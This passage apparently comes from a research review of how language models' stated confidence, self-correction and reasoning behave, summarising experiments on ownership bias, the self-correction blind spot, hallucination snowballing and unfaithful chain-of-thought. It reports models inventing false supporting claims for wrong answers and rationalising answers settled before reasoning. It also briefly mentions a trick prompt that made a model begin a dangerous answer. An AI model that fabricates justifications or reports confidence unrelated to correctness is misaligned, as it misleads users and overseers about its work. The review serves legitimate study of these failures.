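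Training can make reasoning raise a model's confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. *CALIBER* describes a model trained to give calibrated confidence both before and after it reasons. On a set of maths problems, the confidence of one of the model's two sizes rose from 79% to 84% in answers that turned out to be right and fell from 63% to 55% in those that turned out to be wrong. More reasoning can also help without such training. On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models that reasoned briefly stayed confident as the tasks got harder and they missed more solutions, while models that reasoned at length became less confident.

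Stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran did not tell the models about this choice before they rated their confidence.

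Kumaran then measured how well each kind of confidence predicted two things: whether the answer was right, and whether the model went on to commit to it. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer (or committed one) had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong (or withheld) one, so 0.5 is guessing. For four models answering without reasoning on two benchmarks, the results were:

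| | Verbal confidence | Token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score for predicting correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Median advantage in predicting commitment over correctness | +0.13 | +0.02 |

Verbal confidence predicted the model's behavior better than it predicted whether the model was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

One mundane explanation for this gap is that a model commits whenever its confidence is above some threshold. Its confidence would then predict its decisions better than it predicts the truth, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran addressed this by removing the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, with a median score of 0.64, but its score for correctness was 0.49. The test relies on token probabilities being a good proxy for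 the model's evidence, which is reasonable for models that answer directly.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed a similar gap when their reasoning was visible. Token probabilities were a less reliable reference in this setting, as expected if the reasoning had already determined the answer. In four of the seven cases with both measures, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

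Writing reasons could make a model more willing to stand by its answer without making the answer more likely to be right. If stated confidence partly measures that willingness, it could rise too. This is a guess, because Kumaran did not compare confidence ratings given with and without reasons. Confidence does affect what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), strengthening an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B made the model abstain less often, and weakening it made the model abstain more.

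Models can be overconfident without having written any reasons. *Wired for Overconfidence* had two small, 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong, the experimenters replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and asked for the rating again. In some cases the rating dropped sharply, so the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. The experimenters traced what changed inside the network in those cases and found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that pushed the rating up. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed about three-quarters of the signal. Adjusting ten of the components reduced one model's calibration error on a set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11.

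The experiment swapped bare answers, so it isn't known whether a written justification would act on the same components.

### Reasoning that follows the first guess

Confidence can also influence reasoning. In psychology, confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They treated the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options without reasoning as its initial belief, and called the belief strong if most of the probability was on one option. Then they had the model reason, and used a majority vote of four more capable models to determine which answer the reasoning supported.

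The most detailed results are for Mistral 7B on everyday knowledge questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, a larger share of it was about the chosen answer, and it included fewer reasons to reject the alternatives. It was also more likely to support the original choice. Questions the model had got wrong with high confidence mostly stayed wrong, while its answers changed more often when its initial belief was weak. Reasoning lowered its overall accuracy on this test from 71% to 69%, but raised its accuracy on algebra word problems from 22% to 34%.

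These findings are correlational, because Wan and colleagues did not change a model's belief to see whether its reasoning would follow. A strong belief may go with short, one-sided reasoning because the question looks easy. The result is still relevant to the worked example above. If a model tends to write reasons for whichever answer it already favours, it will write them for wrong answers nearly as readily as for right ones. Those reasons are then very weak evidence, and a model that treated them as strong evidence would grow more confident in its initial answer.

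### Arguing for a side

A more direct test is to have a model argue for a position and check whether its view changes. Debates between models are close to this test, but each debater also reads what its opponent writes.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each model argued an assigned side in three speeches and, after each one, privately stated its chance of winning. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

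The models' confidence rose between the first rating, when each had read only its own opening speech, and the last, when it had read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. This suggests that a model's own arguments persuaded it, but the experiment can't establish that because it had no rating before the opening speech and no condition in which a model read the same debate without having written one side of it. The models also rated their chance of winning, rather than the chance that their side was right.

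Other models' arguments can raise confidence too. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed. A model that gave up its answer often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. The debates also corrected 577 wrong first answers that a model had given with over 90% confidence.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests, both before and after a long exchange. After debates in which each model argued a side, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade them, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. In a separate test on political questions, GPT-5 changed its view in 13.5% of cases after reading long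 texts by published authors.

If arguing for a position made models more likely to keep it, they should change their views less often in debate than under persuasion. GPT-5 did, but DeepSeek V3.1 changed more often in debate (44.4% against 37.8%), and GPT-oss changed equally often in both. The persuaders also used techniques chosen to change the models' views, so the two settings differ in more than who was arguing. GPT-5 still changed its mind about half the time when it wrote arguments for one side.

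The clearest case of a model moving towards its own arguments comes from a psychology experiment on GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), the model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him, which moved towards the essay's position. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the lead authors, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) that the model was sometimes assigned a position and sometimes allowed to choose, but was told in the second case that one choice would be more helpful. Its opinion moved further when it had apparently chosen the position itself.

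Critics called these "context window effects", meaning that the essay was still in the conversation and influenced whatever came next. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject that account in *Reply to Cummins et al* and argue that GPT-4o mimics human cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to bring their opinions into line with their actions. Either explanation is compatible with entrenchment, which requires only that the written reasons shift the model's later judgement. It does matter whether GPT-4o's judgement would have shifted as much after reading the same essay attributed to someone else.

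## Do models protect an answer because it is their own?

Several experiments make this comparison with answers instead of essays. The experimenters hide a model's earlier answer, attribute it to someone else, or move it to another part of the conversation, and then check whether the model treats it differently. Most of these answers are just a letter, a number or a short claim. The experiments don't vary whether reasons come with the answer, so they test the ownership effect more directly than entrenchment.

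### Showing and hiding the first answer

In their 2025 experiment on changes of mind, Kumaran and colleagues used questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, replied with a single letter and no reasons. In the second turn, with that letter either visible or hidden, it received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. No such adviser existed, and the experimenters decided whether it would agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. The table shows how often Gemma then changed its mind. (The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

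| What the adviser did | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gave no answer | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Without advice, Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible, but it switched to the other option about one time in eight when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also inflated its confidence. Without advice, its average confidence in its first choice was 21 points too high when the answer was visible, but almost exactly what the first turn warranted when it was hidden.

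To test whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier letter, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. A model can therefore usually reject a mistake that appears as its own, at least when the task is this easy. In another control, they asked about invented cities and listed all the cities' latitudes in the conversation. Visible answers still survived more often than hidden ones, so the effect does not arise only because text in the conversation outweighs what a model learned in training.

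The most direct test of ownership was to tell Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The gap disappeared, with Gemma giving a different answer 31.3% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. (People also sometimes reject their own arguments when an experimenter presents them as someone else's.) This is good evidence for an ownership effect, but it is odd that seeing the answer didn't make Gemma slightly less likely to switch, since a comparable model's choice of an answer is some evidence that it is right.

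Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. If the model chose 25.3, it presumably had some grounds. But it can draw on the same knowledge again in the second turn, so its earlier answer adds almost no new information. Raising its confidence by 21 points amounts to counting the same evidence twice.

The experiment also found the opposite bias, an overreaction to contrary advice. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives the confidence it should then have in its original answer:

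$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 0.56$$

The confidence of the model in the example should fall by about 19 points. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly, on average, as this rule requires. A reaction that strong would lower the confidence in the example to about 27%. Gemma overreacted to supportive advice by only about 10%. When its confidence was below 77%, Gemma switched answers more often than not even if the adviser was only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question.

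When Gemma's answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled out. Gemma's final confidence was about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. This may help explain why models can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. But the experiment's rates combine right and wrong answers, so they don't measure entrenched errors separately. The experimenters aimed for about three-quarters of the first answers to be right, so most of the answers that the models kept because they could see them were probably correct.

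Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found a related bias in how models describe the options they choose. In one experiment, 19 models chose between two candidates, each randomly assigned three good, three bad and three neutral traits. The models then interpreted the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably, but every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably.

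The bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model controlled the decision, much as GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moved further when it had apparently chosen which essay to write. The models in this experiment always gave reasons for their choices, so the results can't show whether the reasons contributed to the bias. The bias also may not depend on the choice being the model's own. A model that picks a candidate for her good traits may interpret her neutral traits in light of the good ones, and it might do the same if someone else had picked her.

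### The same answer in two places

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and measured how confident the models were in it. In the main test, the answer was a single letter with no reasons, and the switch was meant to change only its apparent author. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were, on average, when the answer appeared as their own. The first four rows are averages over six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

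| Questions | P(True) | Stated as a percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School maths | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On the multiple-choice questions, moving the answer into the assistant's message raised the stated percentage by 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

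In the multiple-choice test, the experimenters put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn. Three-quarters of the model's "own" answers were therefore wrong, and most were not what it would have chosen. This makes the test a good measure of the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, but less like a real review. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

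The wording also changed between the two versions. With the answer in the assistant's message, the model had to rate whether "your answer" was correct, and with the answer in the user's message, whether "the answer" was. Part of the gap may come from that one word, though this is still a cue about ownership. (Models can also be more lenient towards risky actions that appear as their own.)

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose the same manipulation as a remedy. They suggest that an application that needs a confidence score should paste the model's answer into the user's message before asking for the score. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced the expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. However, three-quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have improved their calibration. The confidence scores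 for right and wrong options also overlapped heavily in both versions. The remedy reduces a model's overconfidence, but there is less evidence that it helps the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The self-correction blind spot

A lower confidence score does not guarantee that a model will fix its mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured correction directly by placing the same error either in the model's own message or in the user's. The "blind spot" is the share of a model's ability to correct the error that is lost when the error appears as its own:

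$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{error in the model's message})}{P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

For example, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the errors in a set of school maths solutions when they came from the user, but only 1.9% when they were in its own message. Its blind spot, the difference between these rates divided by the first, was therefore 97%. The division is meant to account for how much the model knows, since a model that can't correct an error for a user can't be expected to correct it in its own text.

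Tsui tested 14 models without long reasoning on three sets of errors. The first set contained wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the second, GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake into a school maths solution and followed it through to a wrong answer. The third consisted of wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had produced for harder maths problems. The models' average correction rates were:

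| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's message | In the model's message, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, although the word gives no information about what is wrong.

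Besides apparent authorship, the two conditions differ in where the model starts writing. It starts a new message to respond to an error in the user's message, but when the error is in its own message, it continues from the end of the answer without being asked to check it. It would usually stop there, so a low correction rate may reflect a tendency to end a message after giving an answer. The success of "Wait", which makes it awkward to stop there, fits this explanation. But all the items contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

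Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Human-written examples are mostly polished, and human raters prefer answers without visible mistakes, so the training data contains few texts in which an assistant makes an error and then fixes it. To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included errors and corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school maths, the model corrected 36.3% of errors in its own message, up from 1.9%, but its correction rate for errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. More than 98% of the training examples were unrelated to maths, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than much new maths.

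Reasoning models, which learn from long attempts that often include mistakes and restarts, had almost no blind spot, and some corrected their own text slightly more often than the user's. Qwen3 14B can run with or without long reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, it corrected 11.7% of errors in its own message without long reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" with long reasoning off raised the rate from 11.7% to 86.8%.

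Who appears to have written an answer seems to have some effect on whether a model corrects it. Tsui found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's own. With the text unchanged, shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the "user" pattern raised its correction rate on school maths from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity towards the "user" pattern, so it seems to prompt correction in another way.

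Some of these experiments include reasoning, since the maths errors come with worked steps. But both messages contain the same steps, so we can't tell from the blind spot whether the steps made the error harder to correct.

### Recovery from planted slips

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary models often recover from errors in their own text. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a maths solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, such as moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it itself.

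In one case, the problem gave an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong overtime pay, then identified the mismatch with the problem and corrected itself without prompting. Across a set of school maths problems, it reached the right answer 43.1% of the time when its work had been altered, compared with 96.4% when it had not. With altered work, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 41.8% of the time, three smaller models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were right only 9% to 12% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was right 89.3% of the time.

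This can be consistent with the blind spot because the two studies measure different things. Silver and colleagues measure how often a model recovers from an error, whereas Tsui measures how much less often a model corrects an error in its own message than the same error in a user's message. Tsui's figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B corrected about 88% of the school maths errors in the user's message. A model that corrected 43.1% of the same errors in its own message would still have a blind spot of about 51%.

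The raw recovery rates are also closer than the headline results suggest. In Tsui's tests, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 27.5% of school maths errors in its own message, a lower rate than in the tests by Silver and colleagues, while Qwen 2.5 72B corrected 58.0%, a higher rate. The slips in the study by Silver and colleagues came early, before the final answer, so the model had several chances to notice them in the rest of the solution. In Tsui's maths sets, the solution already led to a wrong answer. That may make recovery harder, but it can't be the only difference, because Qwen's rate was higher.

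Silver and colleagues also repeated the test with beginnings that another model had written but that still appeared in the assistant's message. This made little difference to the two large ordinary models, with Llama recovering 46.4% of the time and Qwen 39.0%. But the recovery rate of QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual self-checking. Together with the result that Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer once told that it came from another model, the Llama and Qwen results suggest that an ownership effect depends mostly on who appears to have written the text.

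### Natural errors

Silver and colleagues suggest that these planted slips may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes, because a model would rarely have produced the slips itself. On harder maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from the planted slips a little more than half the time. When Tsui gave the same two models another model's complete wrong solutions to similar problems, they corrected only 24.6% and 15.4%, respectively. The two tests differ in other ways too, but real errors from a model seem to have been harder to correct than planted ones.

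Tsui also tested natural errors, which three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on maths and factual questions and had not corrected. When Tsui moved each error into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the rates on one benchmark only to about 10% to 13%. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, had corrected 65.2% of the planted school maths errors under the same conditions.

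This is probably because planted errors fall on questions the model can usually answer, while natural errors are concentrated on questions it can't. Changing the apparent author of a mistake won't help a model correct it if the model can't answer the question.

Tsui describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of its errors that a model knows enough to catch. But the figures could be too high as a measure of the ownership effect. Tsui selected mistakes that the models had failed to correct, so the correction rate in the original message was zero by definition, and any mistake a model corrected by chance on a second attempt would be counted as an effect of moving the text. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each.

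The 64.5% blind spot is therefore a poor guide to how many real errors survive because they appear in the model's own output. Out of 100 natural errors by these small models, moving the text to the user's message would have fixed roughly 4 to 11. The other 89 or more survived even when they appeared to be someone else's. The share fixed could be higher in stronger models, which have more knowledge and can probably recognize more of their errors, but it could be lower if they already correct most of those errors as they write.

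### One false claim under different labels

Tsui's comparison changed both the label on the error and its place in the conversation. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to isolate the effect of the label. They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a block of text marked as the model's own thought, and kept the problems on which the model then failed to correct it. Every version of the test ended with the same instruction for the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

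In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's thought. In the other versions, a byte-identical copy also appeared in a user message, a calculator's output, or a system message that presented it as a stored memory. No version gave reasons for the claim, so the experiment varied the claim's apparent source but not its justification.

Chen and colleagues measured how often the model explicitly said that the claim was wrong. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic problems, in 12 combinations of model and task. These are some of the results:

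| Model and task | Thought only | Copy from user | Copy from calculator | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The most effective label raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 12 remained significant after the experimenters corrected for the number of comparisons. The effect was smaller or absent where the model already flagged most of the errors. DeepSeek R1, tested separately in 57 trials, flagged the claim every time under every label. But reasoning does not always remove the gap, since the memory label raised Qwen3 30B's rate by 30 percentage points even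 in reasoning mode.

Each combination had only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and small differences between labels mean little. The selection of problems probably also widened the gap, because Chen and colleagues kept only those on which the model had already failed to correct the claim in its own thought, but did not select for failure under the other labels.

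The extra copy is a more serious complication, because repeating a claim just before asking for an audit may draw attention to it. The experimenters tested this with Qwen 2.5 72B on maths by putting both copies in the model's own thought. The model then flagged the claim in 23.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% when there was only one copy and 70.0% when the second copy was in memory. So repetition alone explains little of the increase.

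Another set of tests varied the wrapper, meaning the marks and labels around the copied claim. For the same model and problems, the results were:

| Wrapper around the claim | Claim flagged |
|---|---|
| No copy, claim in thought only | 16.7% |
| Square brackets | 33.3% |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Plain opening and closing tags | 40.0% |
| System message, nonsense label | 30.0% |
| System message, "retrieved" label | 63.3% |
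| System message, "memory" label | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, without changing its role, produced up to 23 points of the 53-point increase. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to the role label. But a system message with a nonsense label did no better than brackets, so the system role seems to have contributed little by itself. The words "memory" and "retrieved" mattered more, perhaps because they present the claim as a record that someone might want to check. The copy in the user's message reached 43.3%, one problem better than plain tags. At least on this task, the claim's apparent author explains less of the effect than the paper's emphasis on roles implies. The experimenters did not run the wrapper tests on logic problems, where the user's message worked best.

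Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these results better than the idea that models protect their own text. They argue that a model can verify the claim but has trouble treating part of its own reasoning as a separate object that it can name and reject, an ability they call addressability. General warnings did not help much. When they told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it flagged the claim in only 3.3% of cases. It usually recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the mistake.

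That silent recalculation makes the flagging rates a limited measure of entrenched errors. When the false claim appeared only in their thoughts, Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B already reached the right final answer on 76.7% and 70.0% of the maths problems, and no label changed those rates significantly. Llama flagged the most errors with the memory label, but its accuracy fell to 56.7%. In most cases, then, the models did not carry the false claim into their final answer, whether or not they flagged it.

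A second experiment did find a large difference in the answers. Chen and colleagues took problems that Qwen had solved correctly, inserted a false claim, and used a neutral prompt. Qwen adopted the claim 83.3% of the time when it appeared in its own thought, but no more than 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, the calculator or memory. This is stronger evidence that apparent authorship can protect an error, although the 83.3% comes from one model on one kind of problem. The resistance to outside claims was also easy to remove, since Qwen adopted the false claim 70% of the time when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

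## Do models invent support for answers they have already settled on?

In the experiment with Qwen, the experimenters supplied the false claim, but models also write false claims of their own when they have to support a wrong answer. In one case from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not a prime number and added that it equals 13 × 745. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. The paper calls this pattern hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and in snowballing the model makes an early mistake, then defends it with further false claims, including some that it can identify as false when asked separately.

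### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asked whether numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 were prime, and all of them were. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether they connected two cities, and they never did. A model therefore needed a specific false claim to support a wrong answer, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that wasn't on the list. The researchers then asked the same model about that claim in a new conversation.

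The 2024 version by Zhang, Press and colleagues added Llama 2 70B. The table shows how often two of the models answered wrongly, and how many of the resulting false claims they rejected when shown the claims alone.

| Questions | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, false claims rejected | Llama 2 70B, wrong answers | Llama 2 70B, false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 74.8% | 92.5% | 49.6% | 86.7% |
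| Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 53.0% | 97.0% |
| Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its false claims on average, but only 37% of its false factorizations.

These error rates are high because the models answered too soon. GPT-4's first token was "yes" or "no" on 95.7% of the questions. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and results in complexity theory suggest that this is too little to test a large number for primality or search a long list of flights. So the first word is partly a guess, and every later word depends on it. Once GPT-4 had wrongly written "no, 9,677 is not prime", it could either retract the answer, which it occasionally did, or invent factors to support it.

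The evidence from the primes is weaker than it looks. GPT-4's wrong answer to the prime questions was "no", and the right answer to every follow-up ("Is 9,677 divisible by 13?") was also "no", so a model biased towards "no" would seem to contradict itself even if it couldn't work out factors. In a March 2024 rerun, GPT-4 answered that 494 of the 500 primes were not prime, which looks like a default answer. The flight questions don't have this problem, because the wrong answer was "yes" and the right answer to the follow-up was "no".

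Telling the models to think step by step reduced GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% but did not lower Llama 2's. Even with this prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made errors more than half the time when a question combined three problems, often because they committed early to one of the parts. These models are long out of date, and many newer ones reason before they answer, so the rates don't describe current models.

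A model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has just written may not last long. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a trick prompt that got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin a dangerous answer before it had recognized the request. Even after the model detected that it should refuse, internal patterns associated with grammar and self-consistency kept the answer going until the end of the sentence, and only then did it refuse. This is a single case and involves a refusal rather than a factual error, but it suggests that a model may change its answer more easily at the start of a new sentence, and perhaps more easily still in a new turn.

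### A controlled test

Zhang, Press and colleagues concluded that models make these false claims to stay consistent, not because they lack the knowledge to avoid them. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this explanation by changing the first mistake. They asked three models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, many about obscure facts. The models included GPT-oss and Qwen3.6 27B, which reasons before it answers. They collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it.

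They cut each answer off where it first went wrong, inserted a different fact and had the model continue. When they inserted the right fact, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 answers that the models continued after both replacements, 45% contained a later error after the right fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

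If the first mistake had kept the model from using correct information it had learned, the right fact should have helped more than another wrong one. The model should also have been able to answer the question correctly in a fresh conversation, but the models did so on only 2 of the 111 questions. In nearly all of these cases, then, the model had no correct answer to suppress. The drop in later errors does suggest that what a model writes next depends on the fact it has just stated, whether or not that fact is true.

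Even that conclusion has less support than the size of the drop suggests. Sadi and colleagues chose the 111 answers because they contained claims built on an error, so almost all of them already had later errors. Restarting such an answer from any altered point would probably produce fewer errors on average. They note that some of the original claims may have been separate fabrications that the new beginning happened to make less likely. Rewording the wrong fact without changing its meaning would have been a useful control.

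The two studies are compatible, partly because they tested different kinds of knowledge. A model can check whether 13 divides 9,677 with simple arithmetic, or check a flight by rereading the list, but it has nothing to check its answer against if it never learned an obscure fact. The follow-up questions also differed, with Zhang, Press and colleagues asking about the supporting claim and Sadi and colleagues repeating the original question. GPT-4 might also have failed if the original question about primes had been repeated, since it would probably have given the same quick answer. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment on questions that each model can answer correctly in isolation, which would be a fairer test of suppressed knowledge.

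Text in the conversation can override what a model learned in training. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement in a passage of true ones, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pythia 2.8B, a small model, repeated the false statement on 264 of 279 test items about facts it had stated correctly without the passage. Mamba 2.8B, trained on the same data but without attention (the mechanism transformers use to look up earlier text), did so on 210. Part of this effect is instruction-following, because the examples in the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the passage.

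### Answers that come before the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a reader can't tell from the text whether it had already settled on that answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought off after each sentence and recorded the answer the model would give at that point. If the remaining sentences don't change the answer, the model had probably settled on it before writing them. The researchers warn that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be accurate.

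Cox and colleagues looked for the answer inside the model instead. They used five small Gemma and Qwen models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible or whether a story contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the experimenters recorded the model's internal activity at the final colon, before it had written any reasoning. They averaged this activity over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

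$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}} \qquad\qquad \tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

The result, *w*, is a direction in the model's internal activity that points towards "yes". On new questions, the experimenters predicted the model's answer from how closely its activity at the colon lined up with *w*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.81 to 1.00 on three kinds of question and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which makes sense if the models were working out those answers as they wrote.

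A direction can predict the answer without influencing it. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the direction (*αw* in the second formula) to the model's activity *x* while it wrote. This often reversed answers that had been right, and it always worked better than adding a vector of the same size in an unrelated direction.

The reasoning changed along with the answers. In one example, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without interference, it reasoned from a true premise and answered correctly. When the experimenters pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. Some of the reasoning was incoherent, especially when the experimenters pushed hard.

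The false premises are better evidence of rationalization than the conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have produced those conclusions by acting directly on the word "yes" or "no", without the model trying to justify anything. But the false premises have another possible explanation. Cox and colleagues think the direction represents a general concept, such as "implausible", rather than the answer itself. Weakening that concept might have led the model to misremember Messi's sport first and then reason correctly from the mistake. They also tried a reasoning model and had some success predicting its answer but little success changing it.

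### One question, 210 times

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a naturally occurring error. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking and justified it fluently. Jo then put the same question to Qwen3 8B under several system prompts, with long reasoning turned on in half the runs.

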